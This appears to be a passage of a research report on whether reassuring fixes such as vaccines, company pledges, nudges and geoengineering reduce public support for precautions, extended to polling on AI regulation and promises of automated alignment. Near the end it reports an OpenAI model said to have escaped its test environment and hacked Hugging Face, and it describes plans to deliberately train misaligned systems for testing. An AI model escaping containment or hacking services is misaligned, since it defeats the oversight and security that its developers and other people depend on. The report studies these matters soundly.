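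The study surveyed 1,617 Swedes between December 10 and 13. Sweden had fewer compulsory restrictions than most of Europe, so more depended on what people chose to do. A randomly chosen half read that some vaccines were more than 90 percent effective, that vaccination had begun in some countries, and that the European Union would probably approve a vaccine by the end of the month. They then answered questions about their plans. The other half answered the same questions before reading the text.

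Seven of the questions were about future precautions, such as avoiding social contact, staying two metres away from others and washing hands more often than usual. Three more were about whether people would quarantine themselves, warn their contacts and wear a mask outside the home over the next two weeks if they developed mild symptoms the next day. Participants also said whether they would join a voluntary stay-at-home programme, in nine versions that differed in length, hours allowed outside and compensation.

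People who had read about the vaccines planned to take fewer precautions. The average of their ten answers was 0.18 SD lower (p < 0.01), and the difference was fairly similar for each answer. Willingness to join the stay-at-home programme was 4 percentage points lower, or 0.12 SD (p < 0.05). The preregistered analysis adjusted only for characteristics such as age, income and education, and the estimates hardly change without the adjustment.

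The 0.18 probably understates the effect relative to other experiments, because it is measured in SDs of a single answer, and an average of ten answers varies less between people than one answer does. With two equal groups, an effect of *d* SD explains *d*²/4 of the variance in an outcome. The vaccine text explained about 2 percent of the variance in the average, which implies a fall of roughly a quarter of the average's SD. By comparison, the results of the 2024 experiment on solar geoengineering make a fall of more than about 0.06 SD unlikely.

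The order of the questions complicates the comparison. Before describing their plans, people who read the text answered questions to check that they had read it and two questions about when the pandemic would end. The control group did none of this beforehand. Thinking about a return to normal life may have made people less cautious even without the vaccine news, and answering later in the survey may have had a small effect too. A control group that read an equally long text on another subject and answered the same questions about the end of the pandemic would have ruled out both explanations.

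The survey also measured what people planned to do rather than what they did. In an earlier study, people who reported being more careful on such questions were also more likely to buy a mask and look up information about the pandemic. That makes the answers meaningful, but it doesn't show that people whose answers shift after reading a text go on to behave differently. The published article's title refers to "willingness" to distance, which is more exact than the working paper's title.

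### Why people relaxed

Andersson and colleagues think that the news made people expect the pandemic to end sooner. To test this, they had the control group describe their plans, then had half of them read the vaccine text before answering questions about the end of the pandemic, while the other half answered first. Those who had read the text agreed more strongly (by 0.15 SD, p < 0.05) that life in February 2021 would start to look as it had a year earlier. They also expected restrictions to end a little sooner, but that difference was not significant.

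This shift is too small to explain much of the fall in caution. Suppose that each SD of optimism about February reduces caution by 0.3 SD. The path through optimism then accounts for

0.15 × 0.3 = 0.045 SD,

a quarter of the observed 0.18. To explain all of it, each SD of optimism would have to reduce caution by 1.2 SD, which is far more than a belief like this usually does. One question about February may be a poor measure of optimism, or other reactions may have mattered more. The researchers suggest two: good news may put people in a good mood, which makes risks seem smaller, and thinking about normal life may make them impatient to have it back.

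People don't necessarily notice such a change in themselves. *Public perceptions of non-adherence to pandemic protection measures by self and others* reports on British focus groups from the same period. In the five groups that met after Pfizer and BioNTech announced their trial results on November 9, 2020, participants worried that the virus was losing its "fear factor" and that other people would relax. None said the news would make them less careful themselves. Corner and Pidgeon's more altruistic respondents likewise expected only other people to slacken in response to geoengineering, but the Swedish result suggests that some people who make such predictions are wrong about themselves.

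Evidence from vaccination campaigns is mixed. *From Isolation to Containment* reports a survey taken after a campaign had begun, in which 17 percent of people said they had become less careful about distancing, 14 percent said they had become more careful, and 69 percent reported no change. Among people who had received a first dose, 13 percent reported becoming less careful, compared with 19 percent of those who had been neither vaccinated nor infected. In *Association between the COVID-19 Vaccine and Preventive Behaviors*, a study that followed the same people in Japan over time, participants stayed at home more after they were vaccinated. The researchers had expected the opposite, and attribute this to social norms and official advice to remain careful.

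Neither study assigned vaccination at random, and people who get vaccinated early may be unusually cautious. Expecting a vaccine also differs from having had one. Clinic staff can tell people to keep their distance when vaccinating them, but someone who only reads a headline about a vaccine may not get that advice.

### Whether easing off was a mistake

A vaccine that will arrive soon makes caution more valuable, at least for someone who thinks ahead, because avoiding the virus until then may mean never catching it unprotected. If no vaccine is coming, avoiding the virus this month may only delay infection.

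Suppose that a careful month spares a person a 5 percent risk of infection. If no vaccine is coming, and she has an 80 percent chance of catching the virus later anyway, the chance that her month of care saves her from infection altogether is

0.05 × (1 − 0.80) = 0.01, or 1 percent.

If a vaccine next month will reduce the later risk by nine tenths, to 8 percent, the chance becomes

0.05 × (1 − 0.08) = 0.046, or 4.6 percent.

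Because the same effort now achieves more than four times as much, Andersson and colleagues regard the fall in caution as the opposite of what forward-looking people would do.

For some of the questions, though, a lower answer was reasonable. The seven questions about the future had no end date, so someone who expected to be vaccinated in March could plan to be very careful until then and relaxed afterwards, and give a lower answer than before because it covered both periods.

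That defence fails for the questions about symptoms, which covered the next two weeks. No vaccine could have protected Swedes in that time, yet people who had read about vaccines were 0.2 SD less inclined to quarantine themselves. Quarantine mainly protects other people, almost none of whom would have been vaccinated either. The fall in willingness to join a stay-at-home programme is hard to justify for the same reason. So at least part of the reaction seems to have been a mistake.

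Countries that vaccinated faster saw less distancing on some measures but also had fewer infections, so the evidence doesn't show that governments should have kept quiet about vaccines. Andersson and colleagues suggest announcing timing and effectiveness more cautiously, or setting stricter rules while people wait for vaccines.

There is some evidence that cautious wording can prevent reassurance from reducing precaution. *A call for caution regarding infection‐acquired COVID‐19 immunity* reports an experiment with messages about the immunity people gain from having had the virus. Intentions to keep a distance averaged 3.98 in the control group, 3.70 in a group that received a message about immunity (about 0.3 SD lower) and 4.01 in a group that received a cautious message. Intentions to cover one's face followed the same pattern, while intentions about hygiene differed little between groups.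 Immunity after an infection is protection that a person already has, so the comparison with a promised vaccine is loose. But as with Raimi's major and partial solutions, the amount of reassurance in the message seems to have mattered.

### Company pledges in place of rules

A company that fears regulation can lobby against it or promise to solve the problem voluntarily. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, tested whether such promises reduce demand for regulation. They ran experiments with voters, activists and government officials, all of whom can press for environmental regulation. The National Audubon Society, an American bird conservation group, helped them reach the activists.

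*Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, by Dana and Nadler, describes experiments on six environmental issues. Participants learned about companies' voluntary programmes, and the researchers measured how much they still wanted the government to act. One proposed rule was a ban on all plastic packaging for food and drink.

Fairly modest programmes made all three groups less interested in strict government rules. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry took part. Malhotra and colleagues argue that companies can use modest programmes to head off stricter rules. If so, a company that fears regulation has good reason to persuade its competitors to join.

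The result for officials is especially useful because most experiments on promised fixes include only members of the public. An official who hears that an industry is already acting may turn to another problem, even if voters haven't noticed. But officials answering a survey don't face lobbyists or a vote, and the experiments can't show how many real rules have failed because of a voluntary programme.

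A fall in demand for rules after a pledge need not be irrational. Kolcava (2022), in *Greenwashing and public demand for government regulation*, uses a simple model to explain why. It describes demand for an additional rule as

*R* = *R*(*P*(*L*), *M*(*L*)),

where *L* is how much people think companies are already doing, *P* is how much they think a further rule would help the environment, and *M* is how costly they think further action would be. If companies seem to be doing more, a rule has less left to achieve, so *P* falls. The remaining improvements are also likely to be the expensive ones, so *M* rises. Both changes reduce *R*.

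For example, a rule that cuts packaging by 20 percent looks less attractive once companies have pledged to cut it by 5 percent on their own, because the rule would add only about 15 percentage points. Supporting the rule less is sensible if the companies keep their pledge, but it is a mistake if they don't, or if people treat the 5 percent as though it were 20.

Economists disagree about whether this harms the public. Dana and Nadler note that replacing a rule with a pledge is sometimes beneficial, because self-regulation can save the costs of making and enforcing rules, but that the benefits may be smaller than those of regulation and depend on companies being sincere. *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, a mathematical study of the contest between companies, activists and regulators, also concludes that the possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs but causes delays.

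### Accusing the companies of greenwashing

If a pledge reduces demand for rules, exposing it as empty should restore that demand. Kolcava tested this on 2,112 Swiss voters in late 2019. The accusation in his experiment was greenwashing, which means exaggerating or lying about how much one does for the environment.

Half the experiment concerned plastic waste from shops and half concerned emissions from imported cars. Everyone first read an introduction that mentioned that strict rules could be costly for consumers. Chance then decided what came next:

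- The control group read about a procedure that members of the Swiss parliament use to request new laws.
- The pledge group read that companies see themselves as environmental pioneers and are already acting. In the version about plastic, retailers promised to save at least 12,000 tonnes of packaging by the end of 2020, almost 5 percent of all plastic waste from Swiss households.
- The accusation group read the same pledge, followed by what looked like a magazine article. In the version about plastic, the article argued that paper packaging is no better than plastic and that "green" claims are often a bold lie.

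The accusation damaged the companies' image. People who read it rated the voluntary measures as less effective than the control group did, by 0.68 points on a scale from 1 to 7 (0.41 SD). They also agreed more that protecting the environment is not in the companies' economic interest, by 0.48 points (0.24 SD).

Their opinion of regulation hardly changed. The table gives the differences from the control group in SDs, calculated from the published coefficients, with 95 percent intervals:

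| Proposed rule | Pledge only | Pledge and accusation |
|---|---|---|
| Retailers must report on their use of plastic | −0.12 (−0.26 to +0.03) | −0.10 (−0.24 to +0.04) |
| The law should drastically reduce disposable products | −0.08 (−0.22 to +0.07) | −0.02 (−0.17 to +0.12) |
| Car importers must report on emissions | −0.02 (−0.15 to +0.12) | +0.13 (−0.01 to +0.26) |
| The law should drastically reduce petrol and diesel cars | +0.07 (−0.07 to +0.20) | +0.09 (−0.04 to +0.22) |

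None of these differences is significant at the usual level. The accusation had its clearest effect on support for reporting by car importers, which was 0.27 points higher than among people who had read only the pledge (p < 0.05). Kolcava concludes that short-run changes in public opinion are unlikely to keep companies honest, and that organised campaigns and petitions matter more.

The column for the pledge alone is more direct evidence on crowding out. It shows no clear sign that the pledge reduced demand for rules, although for plastic the intervals include falls of more than 0.2 SD. This seems to conflict with the American results, possibly because the pledge failed to reassure people. Those who read it thought that companies were making more effort, but they didn't rate the voluntary measures as more effective than the control group did. In Kolcava's model, people have no reason to want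 fewer rules unless they believe that companies are achieving more. The text about plastic also stated how little household waste the pledge would save, which may have made it less reassuring.

Participants' firm opinions may also have limited the effect. Before the experiment, 88 percent of them put plastic waste or car emissions among the three most important environmental issues in Swiss politics. In the control group, support for reducing disposable products by law already averaged 5.1 out of 7, which left limited room for the accusation to increase it.

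The pledge and the accusation did change how responsible people held consumers for plastic waste. Compared with the control group, people who read the pledge held consumers less responsible, by 0.31 points, and people who read the accusation held them more responsible, by 0.42 points. Some readers who learned that companies were misleading them may have concluded that they should buy fewer packaged salads, not that parliament should pass a law.

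Reactions to the pledge also differed by politics. It reduced support for rules among people on the left and people with strong environmental attitudes, who usually want more regulation. Support rose slightly among people on the right, though not significantly. Kolcava suggests that they may see a rule as a minimum standard to be set once companies have acted. These are subgroup comparisons, so the differences could be due to chance. But if the pattern is real, support could fall among the people a campaign for regulation most depends on, even when the average effect is near zero.

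### A nudge beside a carbon tax

Governments also offer cheap substitutes for their own tougher policies. One is the nudge, which steers people by changing how a choice is presented, without forbidding anything or charging them. For example, an electricity supplier can put households on a renewable energy plan unless they opt out.

For a while, the idea that nudges reduce support for stronger policies rested mostly on opinion. According to *The Hidden Cost of Nudging*, an account by the researchers who later tested the idea, the economist Richard Thaler pointed out in a 2017 blog post that its only cited source was a newspaper commentary. Two of the researchers read the commentary, were puzzled by the lack of evidence, and designed experiments with a third colleague.

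The experiments, published in 2019, used two methods. In some, everyone read about both a renewable energy nudge and a carbon tax, usually set at $40 per ton. Half could then choose only between the tax and doing nothing, while the other half could choose the tax, the nudge, both or neither. In the others, the researchers varied whether people decided on the tax or on the nudge first. The table shows the share who supported the tax, with or without the nudge:

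| Participants and design | Tax alone, or tax first | Nudge also on offer, or nudge first |
|---|---|---|
| 201 people, choice of policies | 70% | 55% (p = 0.025) |
| 401 people, choice of policies | 72% | 63% (p = 0.069) |
| 399 people, tax described as painful | 46% | 38% (p = 0.114) |
| 402 people, tax described as painful | 45% | 26% (p < 0.001) |
| 409 people, order varied | 61% | 43% (p < 0.001) |
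| 321 graduates of a public policy school, order varied | 76% | 59% (p = 0.001) |
| 379 people, order varied | 70% | 60% (p = 0.064) |

Support for the tax fell every time. Across the researchers' pooled environmental experiments, the average effect was 0.30 SD (confidence interval 0.22 to 0.37). Expertise did little to reduce the effect, even though more than half of the policy graduates surveyed had held a position in which they influenced public policy.

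A dislike of adopting two policies at once doesn't explain the result. In one experiment, the researchers replaced the energy nudge for some participants with one that enrolled employees in a pension plan. Support for the carbon tax was then 44 percent whether or not the pension nudge was available. Deciding on the tax first didn't lower support for the energy nudge either. Support fell when the cheap policy addressed the same problem as the expensive one, and the researchers found a similar fall in support for expanding Social Security when people could first adopt the pension nudge.

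Many participants misjudged what the nudge could do. In the smallest experiment, they rated it about as effective as a carbon tax, which would reduce emissions far more, and they considered the tax much more painful. Choosing the nudge alone makes sense for someone who believes this.

The last experiment tested whether correcting the belief would increase support for the carbon tax. Among people who decided on the nudge first, 60 percent supported the tax. When the text added that the nudge would have only a small effect because most emissions come from other sources, 72 percent did (p = 0.024). Support rose to 73 percent when the text instead explained that revenue from the tax could reduce other taxes. Neither addition significantly changed support for the nudge.

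In the experiments that offered a choice of policies, unlike in most of those on geoengineering, even people who could choose only the tax had read about the nudge. The difference between the groups therefore came from being able to choose the nudge, not from knowing about it. Somebody who dislikes taxes but wants the government to do something may accept a tax when the only other option is nothing, but choose the nudge when it is available.

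The Americans who voted on a carbon tax after reading about solar geoengineering could only accept or reject the tax. They could not choose geoengineering instead. Magistro and colleagues did let people choose between emission cuts, geoengineering, both and neither, but had no comparison group that could choose only emission cuts or nothing. Geoengineering might therefore reduce support for a carbon tax more than surveys have found so far if both appeared on the same ballot.

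### What separates these fixes from geoengineering

The cases differ in several ways at once:

| Fix | Could people believe it would work? | How soon? | Did it replace the precaution? | Effect on support for precaution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 vaccines | Yes, after successful trials | Weeks to months | Yes, once enough people were vaccinated | Clear fall |
| Company programmes, American experiments | Apparently | Already under way | Partly | Fall |
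| Company pledges, Swiss experiment | Pledge did not raise perceived effectiveness | Already under way | Partly | No clear change |
| Renewable energy nudge | Yes, many overrated it | Ready to adopt | Could be chosen instead | Clear fall |
| Solar geoengineering, balanced text | Text stressed risks and limits | Uncertain | No, text called for both | Little or no fall |

The explanation that best fits these results is how credible people found the substitute. Support fell when people learned that a vaccine had passed its trials, and when they could choose a nudge they considered as good as a tax. It did not clearly fall after the Swiss pledge, which did not convince readers that the companies' measures worked. The geoengineering text in the 2024 experiment even reduced people's confidence in a technological solution.

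In experiments, telling people how little a nudge would achieve restored support for the carbon tax, and the cautious message about immunity avoided the fall in distancing. In Raimi's experiment, a promise that geoengineering would be a major solution reduced support for emission cuts, so geoengineering can also crowd out support for other measures if the claim is strong enough. Credibility also depends on who makes the promise. A company that pledges to regulate itself or make its own AI systems safe has an obvious interest in avoiding rules, yet the American experiments suggest that this doesn't always put people off.

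It is plausible that people relax more easily when relief is weeks rather than decades away, but this explanation has less support. No experiment here varied only the date, and the vaccine text also differed from the geoengineering texts in subject, tone and the kind of precaution it affected. Social distancing is a daily burden that people were already tired of, whereas most respondents will never have to do anything about a fuel efficiency standard.

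Familiarity with a technological fix could make it either more or less likely to reduce support for precaution. Most people know roughly what a vaccine does, so news of one causes little of the alarm that may offset the reassurance offered by putting particles in the stratosphere. But people are also better able to doubt an extravagant claim about something they know. Familiarity with the precaution matters too. The Swiss had thought about plastic waste for years, and their views on regulating it barely changed even when their opinion of the companies did.

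Whether the fix replaces the precaution depends partly on how people see the problem. Kolcava and Bernauer (2021), in *Greening the Economy through Voluntary Private Sector Initiatives or Government Regulation?*, surveyed 1,677 Swiss adults. Those who thought companies and government generally help each other protect the environment supported self-regulation more, while those who thought one gets in the other's way tended to want either self-regulation or government rules, but not both. People were not randomly assigned to these views, but somebody who thinks in either-or terms seems more likely to treat a pledge as a reason to drop a rule.

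The pension nudge provides the best evidence on whether people treat a fix as a replacement for policy, because participants were randomly assigned which nudge they could choose. Both nudges were cheap, immediate and easy to understand, but only the energy nudge reduced support for the carbon tax. Describing geoengineering as an addition to emission cuts may therefore prevent crowding out, both because it promises less and because it gives readers no reason to choose between the two.

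## What is known about public reactions to AI safety messages

Researchers do not seem to have tested whether people still want AI regulation or a slowdown after being told that AI systems will solve alignment (making AI systems act as people intend) or that AI companies have a technical solution. The closest experiments concern a different danger or measure something other than support for rules. Polls show what Americans thought of AI rules and AI companies in 2026, but not how such a promise would change their views.

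### Good news about AI and the environment

Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, come closest to testing this report's question, because they gave people good news about AI and then asked about rules for AI companies. They randomly assigned 2,142 Americans to five groups. Two groups read that AI saves energy and speeds up the move away from fossil fuels, two read that AI uses as much energy as whole countries, and the fifth read nothing. In each pair, one group's text came from a scientist and the other's from a journalist, but the source made almost no difference.

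The table compares people who read good or bad news with those who read nothing. All four scales run from −100 to 100.

| Outcome | Good news | Bad news |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that AI will help the environment | +20.5 | −29.4 |
| Support for stricter environmental rules for AI companies | −4.2 (p = 0.069) | +5.4 (p = 0.027) |
| Support for subsidies for AI-run heating and cooling | +15.4 (p < 0.001) | −6.3 (p = 0.017) |
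| Belief that AI will be good for humanity | +1.8 (p = 0.570) | −10.5 (p = 0.001) |

The evidence that good news lowered support for regulation is weaker than the abstract suggests. For the two policy questions, the researchers tested only for a change in the direction they had predicted, which halves the p-value. In the usual two-sided test, the p-values for regulation are about 0.14 and 0.05, so neither effect is quite significant. The 95 percent interval for the effect of good news runs from about −9.8 to +1.4 points. If the five groups were equally large, the estimate is a fall of about 0.09 SD, and the interval includes falls of up to 0.2 SD.

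The good news clearly reassured people about the environment, so disbelief can't explain its small effect on support for regulation. That support moved by about one point for every five points of optimism, whether the news was good or bad. Even if that ratio is right, a message would have to change beliefs a great deal to make a popular rule lose its majority. People who read nothing averaged 42 on the regulation question, well on the supportive side.

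Good news also increased support for the fix more than it reduced support for the precaution. This may be because the text described energy savings in buildings, which the subsidies would pay for. The bad news was about AI in general, which may be why it also lowered people's expectations for humanity while the good news didn't raise them. Learning that AI saves electricity gives people no particular reason to think it will stay under human control, and the experiment can't show how they would react to a promise about control itself.

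### Safeguards for an AI that may feel pain

A second experiment varied whether an AI company had safeguards. It was part of *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 825 American adults and 582 AI researchers conducted in May 2024. Subjective experience means the ability to perceive and feel, including pleasure and pain.

Participants imagined working at a technology company in 2034 and coming to believe that its largest AI model may have subjective experience. Chance decided whether they read nothing more, read that the company had no safeguards to make painful experiences less likely, or read that it had such safeguards. They then rated their support for the project from −2 (strongly oppose) to +2 (strongly support). The average ratings were:

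| | Nothing about safeguards | No safeguards | Safeguards in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 0.04 | −0.70 | 0.25 |
| AI researchers | 0.52 | −0.60 | 0.54 |

Learning that there were no safeguards sharply reduced support among both the public and researchers, while learning that there were some added little. The gain was 0.21 points among the public (interval about −0.03 to +0.45) and practically zero among researchers. People who read nothing about safeguards may have assumed that a large company would have some. If so, a reassuring message has most effect on people who have just heard that a danger is uncontrolled, and little effect on people who never thought it was.

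This is still far from a test of alignment promises. The safeguards protect the AI from suffering, whereas alignment is mainly meant to protect people from the AI. The safeguards also already exist in the scenario, so respondents don't have to trust a forecast. Finally, the question is about support for a project, which can rise without reducing support for rules, since someone might back the project because of its safeguards and also want a law requiring them at every company. In the same survey, 66 percent of the public and 41 percent of the researchers agreed that governments should already be regulating the development of AI with subjective experience.

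The researchers in the sample had all published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal, but only 6 percent of those who received the invitation took part, so their averages may not represent the field. Random assignment makes the comparison between the three versions more reliable.

### Arguments and counterarguments

By contrast, the website AI Impacts tested alarming messages. Its *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes four informal polls of about 570 Americans in total, 500 of them in the largest. Participants estimated how likely very advanced AI is to cause human extinction or leave humanity largely powerless. They then read one of eleven short texts, rated how compelling it was, and estimated the likelihood again.

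In the first poll, each argument came with a list of counterarguments. Of 40 participants, 21 lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 left them unchanged. When the pollsters removed the counterarguments, more participants raised their estimates than lowered them. In the largest poll, 20 percent raised their estimates, 15 percent lowered them and 65 percent left them unchanged, and the average estimate rose by about 1.3 percentage points.

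These polls are weak evidence that reassurance beats alarm when people hear both, because participants weren't randomly assigned to see the counterarguments. The polls with and without counterarguments took place at different times with different people. The first poll was also tiny, and the answers were noisy. People changed their estimates more often when they answered with a slider, probably because it is hard to select the same number twice. One of the eleven texts was a dummy argument that AI might contribute a lot to music production, and participants found it more compelling than most of the real arguments.

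The argument from expert opinion raised participants' estimates of the chance of extinction the least. A reader of the post suggested that this was because the text gave 5 percent as an example of a chance that experts take seriously, while participants' own estimates averaged 24 percent, with a median of 11. The figure was meant to frighten participants but may have reassured them. The same could happen with promises about alignment, since a statement that worries a specialist may reassure someone who expected worse.

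None of the polls measured support for any policy. A person might lower her estimate of the chance of catastrophe from 20 to 10 percent and want the same rules, because 10 percent is still very high. Similarly, the University of Maryland's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that Americans in both parties were receptive to the argument that regulation may harm innovation, but majorities still favoured all five domestic rules they considered.

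### Where opinion stood in 2026

The public is already uneasy about AI when it hears new promises about the technology. In June 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) asked Americans how the increased use of AI in daily life made them feel. It found that 52 percent were more concerned than excited, 9 percent were more excited than concerned, and 37 percent felt both equally. The share who were mainly concerned rose from 38 percent in December 2022 to 52 percent in the summer of 2023 and has barely changed since, despite three years of alarming and hopeful news.

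Most Americans also think AI is developing too fast. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that 63 percent of American adults said so in February, while 2 percent said it was advancing too slowly, 19 percent were content with the pace and 16 percent were unsure. In a poll for The Economist in late May, YouGov (2026) found that majorities of Democrats (71 percent), Republicans (66 percent) and independents (59 percent) thought AI was advancing too quickly. People can hold this view without supporting a law to slow AI down.

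The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) asked about rules more directly. The institute polls Americans on AI to inform policymakers, and it carried out and published this survey itself. It questioned 1,007 likely voters on June 10 and 11, recruited through online panels that people choose to join. Most of the questions offered a choice between two approaches:

| First option | Second option | Chose first | Chose second |
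|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory safety standards | No regulation | 78% | 8% |
| Mandatory safety standards | Ban on more powerful AI | 66% | 21% |
| Ban on more powerful AI | No regulation | 63% | 17% |
| Required review of the most capable models | Voluntary review | 65% | 22% |
| Standards led by government | Standards led by companies | 62% | 24% |
| No local data centers | Data centers without AI rules | 57% | 21% |
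| No local data centers | Data centers with AI rules | 38% | 47% |

The wording of the options matters. The mandatory standards would prevent people from using AI to make biological weapons and prevent AI from evading human control. Under "no regulation", users would bear all responsibility for illegal activity, which few people would find attractive. The ban would last only until research proved more powerful systems safe.

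A ban on more powerful AI won 63 percent against no regulation but only 21 percent against mandatory standards. Support for the data center ban, which was worded identically in both questions, fell by 19 points when the alternative included AI rules. This resembles the experiments in which a renewable energy nudge drew people away from a carbon tax. But nobody need have changed their mind, since a voter who likes standards best, a ban second and no rules least will choose the ban in one question and the standards in the other. The milder alternative was also a set of government rules, which for data centers included retraining for workers. The institute didn't test a technical solution as the alternative.

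The same poll suggests that people attach conditions to their support for precaution. About 82 percent of respondents agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control. Acquiescence bias probably inflates that figure, because people only had to agree or disagree with a statement. Someone who holds this view could consistently drop the objection if she came to believe that a company had demonstrated control.

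People may not believe what an AI company says about safety. *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports a survey of 1,690 American adults that the polling firm Verasight conducted in June at its own expense. Asked about the regulations that AI companies have proposed for their own industry, 43 percent said the proposals were designed primarily to benefit the companies, 9 percent said primarily to protect the public, 15 percent saw both motives equally, and 33 percent weren't sure. The wording may have influenced the result, because the first answer described companies as shaping the rules to favour themselves and the second described them as "genuinely trying to prevent harm".

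When companies and the government disagree about safety, 49 percent of respondents wanted the government to have the final say, 16 percent wanted the companies to have it, and 35 percent were unsure. But when Verasight asked whom people trusted more to judge whether a particular model from the AI company Anthropic was safe, 56 percent said they didn't know enough about the situation, which means many people have yet to form a first impression of a safety claim.

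Verasight also found that 89 percent supported compulsory disclosure of safety tests and 89 percent supported independent review before release. Its answers for and against add up to 100 percent, so respondents apparently couldn't say they were unsure. The AI Policy Institute, which counted unsure people separately, found 71 percent support for mandatory safety testing before release. Support is high in both polls, but the level depends partly on whether respondents can say they are unsure.

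People seem to care more about safety than about who provides it. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) reports a conjoint experiment conducted in December 2025 with 14,239 people in seven countries. Participants chose between pairs of proposals for regulating AI at work, in policing or in war. A proposal's chance of being chosen was 12 percentage points higher if it put safety before innovation, but only about 3 points higher if it put governments rather than companies in charge. If these effects are additive, people would usually prefer a company-run scheme that puts safety first to a government-run one that puts innovation first.

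Americans, Britons, Germans and Chinese preferred government authority, Brazilians slightly preferred companies, and Indians and South Africans had no clear preference. All the proposals were forms of regulation, so the experiment didn't test whether people would accept a company's technical assurance instead of regulation.

### Perceived risk and support for a slowdown

A promise that makes AI seem less dangerous might lower support for rules. The best-known evidence for a link between perceived danger and support for rules comes from *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025), which analysed a survey of 1,099 Americans from the summer of 2023. The paper measured perceived risk with four statements, including that AI is likely to cause human extinction and that it may harm future generations. Its measure of support for a slowdown combined answers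 about public campaigns and government regulation to slow AI development. Its measure of support for bans covered AI smarter than humans, the data centers that could train it, and sentient AI.

People who saw more risk more strongly supported both a slowdown and bans. Each additional standard deviation (SD) of perceived risk was associated with 0.49 SD more support for a slowdown and 0.59 SD more support for bans, with politics, age, other personal characteristics and several kinds of trust held constant. Perceived risk and these other factors together accounted for 46 percent of the variation in support for each policy.

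If the figure of 0.49 were entirely causal, a message would have to lower perceived risk by 0.2 SD, about a third of a point on the seven-point scale, to reduce support for a slowdown by 0.1 SD. But Bullock and colleagues measured everything once, in the same questionnaire, and did not randomly assign people to see more or less risk. Some people may be wary of new technology in general, and so both rate the risks as high and favour a ban, without one causing the other. Others may first decide that they want AI stopped, perhaps to protect their jobs, and then agree with any statement that makes it sound dangerous.

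Acquiescence bias could also contribute, because all the statements about risk and bans were worded in the same direction. The slowdown questions provide a rough check, since one statement favored regulation that slows AI and the other opposed it. On a scale from 1 to 7, perfectly consistent answers to the two would add up to 8. The average answers were 4.90 and 3.40, which add up to 8.30, so people agreed slightly too readily, but not nearly enough to explain such a strong association.

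Even if the link between perceived risk and support for precaution is fully causal, that wouldn't show that reassuring messages lower support, because they may not lower perceived risk. Someone who has never worried about losing control of AI would learn from a promise to solve alignment that the problem is unsolved, and could come to see AI as riskier.

The survey also measured trust in AI companies, which is closer to the promise itself. This measure averaged three answers, including one on whether the creators of an AI can control all its current and future versions. Each additional SD of trust was associated with 0.27 SD less support for a slowdown, or 0.14 SD less when the researchers also controlled for perceived risk. People who think companies have AI under control may see less danger and therefore less need to slow down. The result could also reflect a general enthusiasm for AI that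 shapes people's answers. The association between trust and support for bans disappeared when the researchers controlled for perceived risk.

Lundgren and Tallberg likewise found that people who saw AI as risky were more supportive of regulation and put more weight on safety. Trust in technology firms, however, was not significantly associated with believing that AI needs regulation. The two results are compatible, because someone can trust a company enough to let it keep building AI and still want it regulated.

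### Focus groups and message testing

Organisations that want to influence policy often test their messages on small groups. These tests can suggest why people react as they do, but they are weaker evidence than the experiments because they usually have no comparison group and the testers are looking for a message that works.

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) summarises one such project from July and August. Participants in a dial test turn a dial to show how they feel about what they are hearing, which in this case was a script in favour of AI safety rules. In the first round, the script justified fears of catastrophe with warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In the second round, the script instead described how an OpenAI model had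 escaped its test environment that summer and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Both groups then found catastrophe plausible.

Engagious may be right to credit the real incident, but it had also rewritten other parts of the script, and the summary omits the number of participants. In the first round, participants favoured the six proposed rules, which included government testing and a "kill switch", whether or not they worried about catastrophe. If that is generally true, calming fears of catastrophe would reduce support for the rules only slightly, because present concerns such as jobs, privacy and harm to children would remain.

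Engagious also tested an optimistic script that argued against regulation. Participants didn't believe many of its claims about longer lives, more food and a growing economy, and they didn't accept that AI would solve its own energy problem. By contrast, readers in the experiment by Brodeur and colleagues became much more optimistic about AI and the environment after reading a short text about energy savings in buildings. A specific, modest claim may be easier to believe than a list of sweeping promises, but the two studies differ in too many other ways to establish this.

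## What the findings predict for promises that AI will align AI

Automated alignment means using AI systems to do the research that makes AI systems safe and faithful to human intentions. Promises about it can also be modest or sweeping. A modest promise is that AI systems will help human researchers work faster, while a sweeping one is that the systems will take over the research and finish it.

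Developers teach AI systems how to behave partly by having people rate their answers. This works only while people can tell a good answer from a bad one, and nobody can carefully read a million lines of computer code in an afternoon. If AI systems become much more capable than their human supervisors, they will need another kind of supervision, which nobody yet knows how to provide reliably. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) asks whether AI could help provide it: "Could our language models be used to help align themselves?"

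### From OpenAI's 2023 plan to the current promises

In July 2023, OpenAI formed a team to align AI systems much smarter than people. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the team would build an AI system about as good at alignment research as a human, then use vast amounts of computing power to scale up its work. To make sure that this automated researcher was itself aligned, OpenAI planned to:

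- train it on tasks that people find hard to judge, with other AI systems helping to evaluate the results
- search automatically for bad behaviour and for warning signs inside the system
- deliberately train some misaligned systems, to check that its tests would catch them.

AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), a podcast interview with one of the team's two leaders, sums up the last stage as "using it to solve the rest of the problem". OpenAI gave the project four years and set aside 20 percent of the computing power it had already secured. It also said that success wasn't guaranteed and that managing the risks would require new governance institutions. Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024) reports that top leaders left the company in May 2024 amid a complaint that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

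OpenAI still hopes to automate alignment research. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), it wrote that automated research "could help us solve alignment" and that it was making strong progress towards an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Under the 2023 plan, a similar tool was meant to solve alignment by July 2027. OpenAI also admitted that it doesn't yet know how to get safely to AI that fully improves itself, and that progress on alignment may not keep pace.

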